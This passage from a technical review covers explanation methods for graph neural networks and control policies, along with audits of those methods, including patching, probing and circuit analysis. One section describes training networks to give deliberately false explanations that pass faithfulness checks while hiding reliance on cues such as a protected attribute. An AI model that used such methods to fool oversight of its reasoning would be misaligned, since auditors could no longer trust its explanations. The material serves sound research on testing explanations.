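*Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems* (Lee and Mitrai, 2026) tests an explainer on a graph neural network (GNN) that predicts control actions. The task is to adjust the flow into a chemical reactor at 20 points in time so that the concentration inside follows a target. Ramping constraints limit how quickly the flow can change, and mass-balance equations describe how the concentration responds. A conventional solver can find the best plan, and Lee and Mitrai trained the GNN to predict the solver's plans, using 10,000 examples with 15% held out for testing.

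They represent each problem as a graph with one node for every variable and one for every constraint. An edge connects a variable to each constraint that contains it. This allows GNNExplainer to mark the constraints that influenced a prediction. On one test problem, the GNN's flow rates differed from the solver's by 2.4% on average, and GNNExplainer ranked these edges highest for the first flow rate:

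| Variable and constraint | Score | Status in the solver's solution |
|---|---|---|
| First flow rate, mass balance at step 1 | 1.00 | Equation |
| Concentration at step 19, mass balance at step 19 | 0.96 | Equation |
| First flow rate, limit on increasing the flow | 0.90 | Inactive |
| First flow rate, limit on decreasing the flow | 0.85 | Active |
| Concentration at step 17, mass balance at step 17 | 0.79 | Equation |

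A constraint is active when the solution is exactly at its limit. The solver's plan reduced the flow as quickly as allowed, so the limit on decreasing it was active. Lee and Mitrai describe the result as partial agreement. It is weak evidence, because the equations hold in every valid solution, which leaves only two edges to check. These are opposite limits on the same change, so they cannot both be active, and an explainer that always marked both would agree with the solver whenever either was active. GNNExplainer also gave the inactive limit the higher score.

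The two late steps are surprising in an explanation of the first action. Lee and Mitrai suggest that they may appear because the GNN includes an average over the whole graph in every prediction, or because GNNExplainer settled on a poor solution. The explanation would be faithful to an odd feature of the GNN in the first case and wrong in the second. Comparing the marked edges with the active constraints cannot show which case applies.

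Lee and Mitrai acknowledge that their method explains the GNN's predictions, not necessarily the solver's behaviour, and that no "correct" explanation is available. The comparison therefore shows that GNNExplainer can pick out a constraint that matters in the control problem, but not that the GNN made its prediction by working out which constraints were active.

The GNN's inputs give a further reason for doubt. The ramping limits varied between problems, but the paper's formulas replace them with 1 and the ratio of the lower limit to the upper, which is always −1 because the limits are symmetric. If the code follows these formulas, the GNN has no information about how tight the limits are, so doubling the permitted rate of change would alter the solver's plan but not the GNN's prediction.

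## Proofs and tests of explanations that hide what the model used

Researchers may know the right answer to a problem but still have to guess how a trained network reached it. To avoid guessing, they can prove results about a classifier whose rule they wrote themselves, or train a network to give explanations they know are false. Both approaches have exposed serious weaknesses in self-explainable GNNs, which select a subgraph and then predict from it, and in several of the tests used to check explanations.

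### Three definitions of a good explanation

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) compares three definitions. Let g(G) be a classifier's answer for a graph G, and let R be a subgraph of G.

- R is a trivial explanation if g(R) = g(G) and no smaller subgraph gives the same answer. The conference version of the paper calls this a minimal explanation.
- R is a prime-implicant explanation if the answer stays the same whichever other parts of G are added to R, and no smaller part of R has this property.
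- R is a faithful explanation if it is both sufficient and necessary.

They score the two halves of faithfulness as

sufficiency = exp(−s)

necessity = 1 − exp(−n)

where s is the share of random changes outside R that alter the answer, and n is the share of random changes to R that do. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is zero whenever necessity is zero. The paper puts the maximum necessity at 1, but n cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives at most 0.63. A perfect explanation would therefore have an overall score of 0.77.

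Suppose a classifier answers yes if a graph contains a red node, and a graph has two red nodes, u and v. Node u alone is a trivial explanation. It is also a prime-implicant explanation, because adding more nodes cannot take the red one away. But v is still there after any change to u, so the answer never changes, and the explanation scores zero on necessity and zero overall. (Azzolin and colleagues prove this with the task "the graph contains an edge", and the same logic applies here.)

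An explanation can score above zero on necessity only if it overlaps every prime-implicant explanation, which here means marking both u and v. The same problem arose with drones B and D when a message from either was enough to send A left. An explanation that is true but incomplete can therefore get a faithfulness score of zero.

### What the smallest explanation leaves out

Trivial and prime-implicant explanations are the same when a classifier makes a positive prediction because the graph contains a certain pattern, such as a red node or an inserted house-shaped motif. Many benchmarks use such tasks, so they test explanations in cases where the smallest one is the most informative.

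The two definitions differ for a task such as "every node has at least one edge". A triangle satisfies this, and a single edge is a trivial explanation because both of its nodes have an edge. A single edge is also a trivial explanation for "the graph contains an edge". Whenever both classifiers output yes, they have exactly the same trivial explanations, so a user could not tell the classifiers apart from these explanations alone.

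Explanations of negative answers can be even less informative. Suppose a graph has three nodes and only two of them share an edge. A person would point to the third node to explain why the answer is no. But any node on its own has no edges, so each of the three is an equally good trivial explanation.

Prime-implicant explanations are more informative, but they can be very large. If the task is to decide whether every node has at least one edge, the explanation of a yes must include edges that touch every node, so a graph of 1,000 nodes needs at least 500 edges. Faithful explanations can also grow large. If the task is to decide whether the graph contains an edge, the explanation with the best faithfulness score is the whole graph.

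Both kinds are also intractable to find in general, because even checking a candidate can require running the classifier on every relevant subgraph. If an explanation marks 5 of a molecule's 30 bonds, there are 2^25 ways to include or leave out the other 25, which gives more than 33 million graphs to check.

Azzolin and colleagues suggest giving the network a second channel consisting of a simple rule about node features. They tested this on a task where the network had to decide whether a graph had more red or blue nodes. The two-channel networks were 100% accurate. Accuracy stayed at 99% to 100% when the subgraph channel was removed, but fell to 50% without the rule. Comparing the numbers of red and blue nodes explains this task better than any subgraph could.

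### A proof that an explanation can be unrelated to the reasoning

The 2025 paper also proves that several popular self-explainable GNNs reach their lowest possible loss exactly when they give trivial explanations. The proof assumes that the network's classifier would classify any graph correctly. In practice, the classifier receives only what the extractor selects, so it only needs to recognise those selections.

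Azzolin and colleagues (2026) give an example of what can happen without that assumption. Each graph has up to 100 red and blue nodes with random links between them, plus one green node and one violet node with no links. The label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. The green and violet nodes are the same in every graph, so they carry no information about the label.

Now consider this network:

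- If there are at least as many red nodes as blue, the extractor selects the green node. Otherwise, it selects the violet node.
- The classifier answers "negative" for green and "positive" for violet. For anything else, it gives a probability of 0.5.

This network is always right, but its explanation is degenerate. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes and uses the violet node only as a code to pass the result to the classifier. A user who sees the violet node marked in every positive graph might wrongly conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive.

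The theorem covers five designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN). It states that if every graph contains a distinct uninformative node for each label, a network that uses those nodes as a code can reach the lowest possible loss. The proof goes through each design's loss term by term. For SMGNN, the loss is

classification error + λ₁ × average node score + λ₂ × penalty for undecided scores

The code makes no errors, so the first term is zero. It gives one node a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, so the second term is λ₁ divided by the number of nodes, and the third is zero. Only empty explanations would give a lower total, and the theorem rules those out.

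The size penalty discourages a better explanation. In a graph of 102 nodes, 60 of them blue and 40 red, a prime-implicant explanation needs 41 blue nodes, so that blue stays ahead even if all 40 red ones are added. With λ₁ at 0.4, the value Azzolin and colleagues use for these data, the penalty is 0.161 for that explanation and 0.004 for the violet node. The penalty for a single blue node is also 0.004, so it does not favor blue over violet.

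The green and violet nodes simplify the proof, but the problem does not depend on them. A second theorem extends the result to larger subgraphs that need not appear in every graph. If these subgraphs are uninformative and no larger than the correct explanation, a code made of them has a loss no higher than the correct explanation's.

Both theorems assume that the extractor gives only two possible scores. They show that degenerate solutions exist but not that training will find them. They also apply only to networks with a built-in extractor. Methods that work after training, such as GNNExplainer, have no second network to pass a code to.

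### Training networks to give false explanations

Azzolin and colleagues next trained networks to give false explanations. They chose which nodes the network should mark for each label, then added a term to the loss that pushed those nodes' scores towards 1 and all other scores towards 0. This requires control over training, which a company that sells access to its own model would have.

They attacked three designs (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN) on four datasets and averaged the results over five training runs. The match is an F1 score for how closely the explanations followed the chosen ones in correctly classified graphs:

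| Data | Nodes the network had to mark | Match, three designs | GSAT accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | Green or violet node | 99.4–99.7% | 100% → 99.1% |
| Images of digits | Background patches in two corners | 93.6–96.3% | 94.7% → 93.8% |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | Hydrogen or carbon atoms | 92.6–95.0% | 80.6% → 79.6% |
| Tweets | Comma or full stop | 59.2–97.2% | 84.0% → 82.6% |

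SMGNN's 59.2% on tweets was the only match below 92%. Azzolin and colleagues attribute it to test tweets that differ from the training data, since the match was 96.5% on tweets similar to that data. Even on the test tweets, the network gave low scores to the words that mattered.

The attack hardly changed accuracy in most cases, but on the digits it raised DIR's accuracy from 41.8% to 94.7%. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that encoding the answer in the explanation may help a network learn. However, the attacked networks trained for up to 1,500 passes through the data instead of 200, and without their usual explanation penalties, so the encoding may not have caused the gain.

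The coloured nodes are the clearest evidence, because green and violet nodes cannot reveal the label. The molecules are less clear, because carbon and hydrogen atoms are part of the molecule's structure, and the argument that they are uninformative relies on them being about equally common in both classes.

In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues produced false explanations that looked right. They coloured two corner patches of each digit image so that the colour revealed the label, then trained networks to mark only the digit and its surroundings. The explanations matched this target with an F1 of at least 99%, and the networks were at least 99.9% accurate on validation data. Swapping the colours for those of other digits cut accuracy to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. Blacking out the digit instead cut it to about 9%, close to chance.

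The networks therefore depended on both the digit and the colours, but their explanations showed only the digit. If the colours had represented a protected attribute such as race, someone reading the explanations would not have known that the network used it. The explanations would also have passed a comparison with the known answer, since they marked only what people expect.

### Testing the tests

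Because these explanations are false by design, they can show whether a test of faithfulness works. Azzolin and colleagues measure this with the rejection ratio, the share of explanations that a test rejects. An ideal test would reject all of them. A sufficiency test rejects an explanation if at least one change outside it alters the prediction, and a necessity test rejects an explanation if at least one change to it leaves the prediction the same. Tests that use random changes have 50 attempts per explanation.

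The table gives the range over the three designs:

| Test | Change to the graph | Coloured nodes | Digits | MUTAG | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid+ | Remove the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Fid− | Keep only the explanation | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Robust Fid− | Remove random edges outside it | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Suf | Replace the rest with part of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
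| EST | Remove random nodes and edges outside it | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

Fid+ did worst on MUTAG, where it accepted at least 95% of the false explanations. Tests of necessity are unsuited to this problem because the classifier does depend on the code. Removing the violet node removes the signal for "positive" and changes the classifier's output, so the node passes as necessary. On MUTAG, removing the explanation can also remove every carbon atom, which would leave little of the molecule for any network to classify.

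Combining Fid+ with Fid− does not solve the problem. If the network receives only the green node, the red and blue counts are equal, both being zero, so the extractor selects green and the classifier outputs "negative", as before. The green node therefore appears both sufficient and necessary.

Two other tests failed on the coloured nodes because they made the wrong kind of change. Robust Fid− removes edges, but this task depends only on the number of nodes. Suf takes the replacement from a graph with the same label, so the majority colour usually stays the same.

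The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which Azzolin and colleagues introduce, keeps the explanation and tries different selections from everything else:

EST(R, G) = the largest change in the output over all graphs G′ that contain R and lie within G

Using the largest change instead of the average prevents many harmless changes from hiding a rare important one. If EST could try every G′, it would check the main condition in the definition of a prime-implicant explanation. Azzolin and colleagues prove that this exhaustive version accepts every prime-implicant explanation and rejects any trivial explanation that is not prime-implicant.

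A test could get a high rejection ratio by rejecting every explanation, so the researchers also trained networks to mark all the relevant nodes, such as every blue node in a positive graph. EST rejected about 1% of these good explanations on the coloured nodes and 1% to 7% on the digits. Suf rejected 76% to 93% on the coloured nodes and 35% to 86% on the digits, so its 99% rejection ratio on MUTAG is weak evidence that it can tell bad explanations from good ones.

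### Why EST missed half of the coloured-node explanations

In practice, EST tries 50 random graphs. Each one keeps about half of the nodes outside the explanation, so the numbers of red and blue nodes usually fall together and the majority color stays the same.

In a graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes, a random selection has a 2.8% chance of removing blue's lead, and the chance that at least one of 50 selections does so is 76%. With 70 blue and 30 red nodes, the chance is 0.004% per selection and 0.2% over all 50, and 1,000 selections would raise it to only about 4%. EST therefore catches false explanations mainly in graphs with similar numbers of blue and red nodes.

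EST's misses come from its random sampling, not from its definition. Consistent with this, its rejection ratio for GSAT rose steadily to about 65% when Azzolin and colleagues allowed more attempts, while the other tests levelled off at around 17% or did not improve. Removing only the blue nodes would expose the violet explanation at once, but to try this an auditor would have to suspect that colour mattered.

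Passing EST with 50 attempts is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is sufficient, especially if the prediction depends on a large majority. A rejection is not conclusive either, because the altered graph may be out of distribution and make the network's prediction unreliable. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a false explanation than to reject a good one.

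Like the fidelity scores, EST cannot detect irrelevant material, so an explanation that marks the whole graph always passes.

### False explanations without an attack

Azzolin and colleagues also found degenerate explanations in networks that nobody had trained to deceive. They used each design's ordinary loss but chose settings that favoured small explanations. These are some of the results:

| Data and network | Accuracy | What the explanations highlighted | Rejected by EST |
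|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes, SMGNN | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes | 86.8% |
| Coloured nodes, DIR | 98.0% | Green and violet nodes | 70.2% |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8% | Background patches | 99.5% |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7% | The digit | 2.4% |
| Tweets, DIR | 82.5% | Punctuation and common words | 49.5% |
| Tweets, SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words | 4.3% |
| Tweets, GSAT | 84.0% | The whole graph | 0% |

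The same design could give good explanations on one dataset and degenerate ones on another. SMGNN marked emotional words in tweets but background patches in images of digits. The last row shows a failure that EST does not detect, as GSAT passed every time by marking everything.

The researchers sometimes put extreme pressure on the model to give small explanations, reducing the fraction of nodes that DIR keeps from 50% to 1% on the coloured nodes and from 60% to 10% on the tweets. Accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points in each case, so an engineer who monitored only accuracy would have had little warning. These results show that degenerate explanations can arise by accident, but not how often they would under normal settings.

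A weaker penalty can instead let irrelevant edges into the explanation. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained from different random starting points gave inconsistent explanations, and traced the inconsistency to weak size limits that let in such edges.

### Running a network on its own explanation

A self-explainable GNN can also be tested by giving it only its own explanation as input. If the explanation contains everything that mattered, the network should select the same subgraph again. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that the second explanation often differs from the first (self-inconsistency). The scores changed mainly on edges outside the known correct explanation, while scores on the correct edges stayed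 fairly stable.

A consistent explanation is always sufficient in one sense. If the extractor selects the same subgraph on the second pass, the classifier receives the same input and must give the same answer. But a sufficient explanation need not be consistent, because the extractor could select a different subgraph that leads to the same answer. The paper's project page nonetheless states that faithfulness implies self-consistency.

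Self-consistency also does not rule out a degenerate explanation. When the coloured-node network receives only the green node, it selects the green node again, so the explanation is perfectly consistent even though it is unrelated to how the network reached its answer.

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* traces the changes to message passing. The first explanation weakens or removes some edges, so the nodes receive different messages on the second pass, which changes their vectors and the edge scores computed from them. The paper's hypothesis is that the nodes at either end of an important edge carry a signal that doesn't depend on their surroundings, while the scores of many other edges depend on what surrounds them.

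The evidence for this hypothesis is limited to correlations in one network on one artificial dataset. The scores of unimportant edges tended to change more when the scores of neighbouring edges also changed, while those of important edges were less sensitive. Under a very strong size penalty, the scores of important edges became unstable too, and accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81%.

The paper uses the instability to correct the scores. If an edge scores m on the first pass and its score changes by Δ on the second, its new score is

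max(0, (1 − ηΔ) × m)

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η at 1, an edge that falls from 0.90 to 0.50 gets a new score of 0.54, while one that falls from 0.80 to 0.78 gets 0.78 and moves ahead of it.

The correction brought explanations closer to the known answers in all 16 combinations of four designs and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only about 4% to 6% to the computing time. Results on Fid− were mixed. The paper treats agreement with known answers as a measure of plausibility, so the gains are evidence that the explanations are more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Tai and colleagues instead fine-tune the network to give the same explanation on both passes, which would not remove a code that is already consistent.

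### From classifiers to policies

All of these experiments used networks that assign a label to a whole graph. Azzolin and colleagues argue that their findings also apply to networks that label individual nodes, and in a 2026 talk they extended the claim to graph transformers and graph foundation models. A robot policy that chooses an action for each node is similar in form to a network that labels nodes, but nobody seems to have published a test that plants known-false explanations in a policy.

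If drone A had a self-explainable policy, the extractor could read every message, choose the route itself, and select B's message for "left" and C's for "right", regardless of what those messages contained. If the classifier could tell B from C, A would fly correctly, and the operator would see B credited with every left turn. The policies in Kailas and colleagues' experiments have no such extractor, so the theorem does not apply to them.

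Some work on policies does prove that explanations are sufficient. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) defines prime-implicant explanations for a run of several steps. Such an explanation lists input features at each step. Fixing those features guarantees that the network takes the same actions whatever values the other features have, as long as each state can follow from the one before.

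They check this with a verifier, a program that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. Unlike random sampling, this gives a guarantee, but it takes a lot of computation. Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, and the most direct way to cover k steps is to verify a network k times as large. Finding an explanation with no unnecessary features takes about one verifier query per feature, while finding the smallest possible explanation can take exponentially many.

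Bassan and colleagues reduce the work by using the links between steps. If a feature keeps its value from one step to the next, fixing it at the first step also fixes it at the second, so the explanation needs to list it only once. Their method produced smaller explanations than earlier formal methods, and took less time, on one grid navigation task and one robot navigation task.

For games with discrete states, *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) uses an exact search to find the connected region of states around the current one in which the policy's action stays the same, and the smallest changes that would alter the action. This describes the policy's behaviour directly, without a second model that might misrepresent it.

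A degenerate explanation would easily pass other checks. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) evaluates its explanation models partly by whether they predict the policy's actions, and reports 83% agreement in certain critical states. An explanation that merely encoded the chosen action would agree 100% of the time without showing why the policy chose it.

EST could be more useful for a small team than for a large graph, because it could try every combination of unmarked messages. If drone A's explanation marks only B's message, there are four ways to keep or remove the messages from C and D. Suppose only D saw the obstacle and the extractor marked B's message as a code for "left". Removing D's message while keeping B's would change A's turn, so EST would reject the explanation.

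## Tests that intervene inside the network

EST changes the graph and observes the output, as removal tests do. Such tests cannot show how a network computed an action, because two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. One policy for drone A might add up the four drones' reports and compare the totals for the two routes. Another might look up the turn in a memorised table, which would need only 256 entries, since each drone reports two numbers that are either 0 or 1. If the two policies always agree, changing the reports cannot distinguish them, but changing a value partway through the computation can. Raising the total for the left route would make the first policy turn right, while the second policy computes no such total.

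### Swapping B's message between two flights

Activation patching replaces a value inside a network with one from another run of the same network. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes running the network on a clean input that gives the correct answer and on a corrupted input that gives a wrong one, then copying one internal value from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the correct answer returns, that value carried information the network needed.

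*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines an interchange intervention as running the network on one input, the base, while setting chosen internal variables to the values they would have for another input, the source. Researchers use the explanation to predict the network's output for each swap, then check whether the actual output matches.

Suppose the explanation is that A turns away from the obstacle B reports. In flight 1, the original example, B sees an obstacle on the right and C sees one on the left. In flight 2, B sees an obstacle on the left, D sees one on the right, and C sees nothing. A's attention weights are the same throughout both flights (0.1 for itself, 0.5 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.3 for D).

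| Run | A's vector | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | (0.1, 0.5) | Left |
| Flight 2 | (0.5, 0.3) | Right |
| Flight 1 with B's message from flight 2 | (0.6, 0) | Right |
| Flight 2 with B's message from flight 1 | (0, 0.8) | Left |
| Flight 1 with D's message from flight 2 | (0.1, 0.8) | Left |
| Flight 2 with D's message from flight 1 | (0.5, 0) | Right |

Swapping B's messages reverses both turns, as the explanation predicts. Swapping D's messages changes A's vector but neither turn.

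In this one-round network, B's message is what B saw, so changing B's sensor readings would give the same result. Patching is more useful when information travels further, because it can test each route separately. Suppose that A cannot hear D, but B and C can, and both pass on D's report unchanged in the second round. D sees an obstacle on the right in one flight and on the left in another, and the other drones see nothing. Changing D's readings in the right-obstacle flight reverses A's turn, but it alters the messages from both B and C. If A's weights are 0.1 for itself, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, copying in only B's second-round message from the left-obstacle flight changes A's vector from (0, 0.9) to (0.7, 0.2), and A turns right. Copying in only C's message gives (0.2, 0.7), and A still turns left.

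A swap can also expose a degenerate explanation, such as one in which the extractor uses B's message as a code for "left". Researchers could replace the message's contents after the extractor has selected it. A would still go left, whereas it would turn right if it were avoiding the obstacle reported in B's message.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Two of the most detailed studies of this kind examine an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent reads a grid and has no GNN, so these studies are only indirect evidence about graph policies. But it passes information between neighbouring squares over several rounds of computation, similar to message passing.

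Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the agent forms a plan before it acts. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the agent's internal values. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. These probes did far better than probes given only the picture of the board. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting, the predictions improved with each round of computation, as they would if the agent were refining a plan.

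A probe can show that information is present but not that the agent uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. Each probe has a vector w for each possible answer, and they added these vectors to the agent's internal state g at chosen squares:

new g = g + w

They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In some levels the choice was between two routes for the agent, and in others between two routes for a box. These are the success rates on 200 levels of each type, compared with random vectors of similar size:

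| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly did more than disturb the agent. But random vectors often worked too, though their success varied widely between vectors, so disrupting the short route was probably sometimes enough to make the agent take the long one. The first-layer box results are the weakest evidence for a plan, since the probe vectors failed in almost half of the levels.

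In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained agent of the same design and were able to read its plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They identified 59 of these as path channels, in which a high value at a square means the agent or a box will move in a particular direction from there.

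To test these labels, they erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute the values from the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

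They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action, using 10,000 moments from ordinary play:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7% |

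The 99.7% result is the least informative, because changing the output layer's inputs should change the output. The box-movement result is better evidence of a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent-movement channels scored low because the agent was often pushing a box, and those channels have no effect during a push.

They also conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because probes give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap is large for agent movement but small for box movement. Bush and colleagues had much more success with probes for agent movement, but they intervened throughout each episode in levels designed to offer two routes, so the percentages are not comparable.

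### How the plan forms, and what remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network builds its plan. Its learned weights extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, about one square at a time. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. When two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Each of these claims implies what an intervention should do. In one level, making the negative values at a wall positive led the agent to plan a path straight through the wall. In tests on cases from 512 levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading 85.1% of the time for channels that hold distant plans, but only 48.9% of the time for channels that hold immediate plans. Negative values in the immediate-plan channels also help to choose between competing paths, which may explain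 the lower rate.

The most surprising prediction was that, if the agent takes the first path to connect, it should prefer a long path with a head start to a short one. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares. The agent chose the longer path. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one two, the agent chose the shorter.

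They also used their account to fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where the plan faded before it reached the target. Scaling up the weights that maintain the plan let the agent solve one type of level on boards of up to 40 × 40 squares. The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

Taufeeque and colleagues do not know how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. They also could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Four other training runs produced similar structures, but all the runs used the same network design and game.

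### Making a graph of the policy itself

In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) turn a policy network into a graph by treating neurons as nodes and connecting those whose activations correlate. They first use a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities of events, to find the states a policy can reach while satisfying a safety property. They then compute the correlations over those states and rank the neurons with PageRank, which gives a high score to neurons with strong links to other high-scoring neurons.

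The main example is a taxi that must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The inputs ranked highest for completing two jobs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. Cutting the connections from those inputs lowered the probability of completing both jobs from 1 to 0.25, about what the taxi would achieve by guessing among the four destinations. Cutting the top three inputs for completing one job lowered the probability of completing it from 1 to 0.

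The cuts show that the policy needs these inputs, but Gross and Spieker do not report cutting low-ranked inputs for comparison. The ranking for one job is also based on only 12 states. One of its top inputs is the x-coordinate of the destination, which never changes during the first job, so any correlation must come from states after the job ends. Two neurons can also correlate because both respond to the same input, even if neither affects the other. The model checker's guarantee covers the taxi's behaviour but not the graph of neurons.

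*REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) records how a policy's weights change during training and represents the changes as a graph. It trains a GNN to mark the important changes and predict how much the agent gains from each training task, then uses these predictions to choose the next tasks. Here the GNN is the explainer, and the policy is an ordinary network.

On simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 4% for a standard agent trained with the same learning algorithm. On six simpler control problems with three algorithms, REVEAL-IT improved the final score in 11 of 18 comparisons, using 10% to 20% less training. These results suggest that the method can help choose training tasks, but they do not show that the marked weights hold the relevant skills. A more direct test would reset the marked weights to their earlier values and check whether the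 agent loses the skill, then do the same with an equal number of unmarked weights.

### Networks that run a known algorithm

In the taxi and Sokoban studies, nobody knew the correct internal explanation beforehand. *Tracr* (2023) avoids this problem by translating a program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A method that cannot find the program in such a network has clearly failed, but the paper calls success only a minimum bar. According to *InterpBench* (2024), this is because the compiled weights look unlike those of trained networks. *InterpBench* instead trains networks with interchange interventions until they implement a known circuit, meaning a set of internal connections that performs a task. But when *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs to the benchmark, 21 of the trained networks failed to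 reproduce their program's behaviour, and only 8 were usable.

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, bring this kind of test to GNNs. They trained a two-layer GNN to compute shortest distances from a source node, as the Bellman–Ford algorithm does:

new distance of v = minimum over neighbours u of (distance of u + length of the edge from u to v)

Earlier theory predicted that the smallest circuit for this GNN would use 10 of its 18,240 internal connections. Patching every connection separately would take 18,240 runs for each input, so MINAR estimates the effects from gradients. It runs the GNN on a normal graph and on a corrupted one with the same nodes and edges but different numbers attached to them. The score for the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

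(z_i′ − z_i) × ∂L/∂ψ_j

where z_i and z_i′ are neuron i's values in the two runs, and the second factor is the rate at which the difference L between the outputs changes with neuron j. MINAR averages the scores over all nodes, because a GNN uses the same neurons at every node. It then joins high-scoring connections into complete paths from input to output.

MINAR found the predicted circuit. The circuit alone had a test error of 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the whole network, and removing it raised the error to more than 21,000. This is strong evidence, but the network was an easy case because it was trained to use as few connections as possible. Simply ranking connections by the size of their weights also found the circuit.

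He and colleagues then trained a GNN to find shortest distances and to determine whether each node was reachable from the source. It was 100% accurate on reachability, even on graphs much larger than those in training. Analysis of its circuit showed that it derived reachability from its internal distance estimate. It multiplied the estimate by −0.2927 and added 2.6463, so it classified a node as reachable if the estimate was below about 9. It should therefore misclassify a reachable node with a larger estimate, an error the test graphs had not revealed.

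### Messages and memories in GNN policies

MINAR's GNNs calculate answers and take no actions. Apart from removal tests, the only clear intervention on messages in a GNN policy seems to be in *ToM2C* (2021), which measures how much received messages affect an agent. Its aim is to cut unnecessary communication, not to check an explanation. No published study appears to have tested an explanation by copying a message or a node memory from one run of a GNN policy into another. MemExplainer, from *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks*, traces relevance back through node memories but does not replace a memory to see what changes.

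*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) shows what such a test could look like, using other communicating agents that plan paths around one another by repeatedly sharing what they intend to do. The experiment changed only the messages each agent sent and left its own updates intact. Performance fell sharply in larger teams when the messages left out the agents' changing intentions, but only slightly when they left out another part. This supports a claim about what the team needs in general, but it doesn't explain why one agent made a particular turn.

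*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test closer to the drone example. One agent knows which entry of a table it needs, and another has the table. The test changes that entry and checks whether the first agent's answer changes to match. The equivalent for drone A would be to change what B reports, keep A's other inputs the same, and check whether A's turn follows B's report.

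### States the network never reaches

Patching may put a network in a state that no real input would produce, just as cutting a graph may produce an out-of-distribution input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes that a network's normal states can form, copying individual numbers between states will eventually produce a state outside that shape. For example, suppose each state is a pair of numbers, and the normal states are those within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). The states (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both normal, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from (0, 0).

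Copying B's whole message is safer because B sent that message on some flight, but the combination of messages can still be impossible. If B's message includes information from D, a swap could make B relay a report of an obstacle on the left while D itself reports one on the right. Adding a probe's vector, as Bush and colleagues did, is riskier because the resulting state may not occur in any run.

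*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patched values far from the network's normal ones. If the patch has less than 10% of the original effect, the library classifies the flagged value as harmless. Otherwise, it classifies the value as a possible sign of a mechanism that the network never normally uses. The warning is useful, but a large effect from an unusual state could still involve the normal mechanism.

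### Different mechanisms that pass the same test

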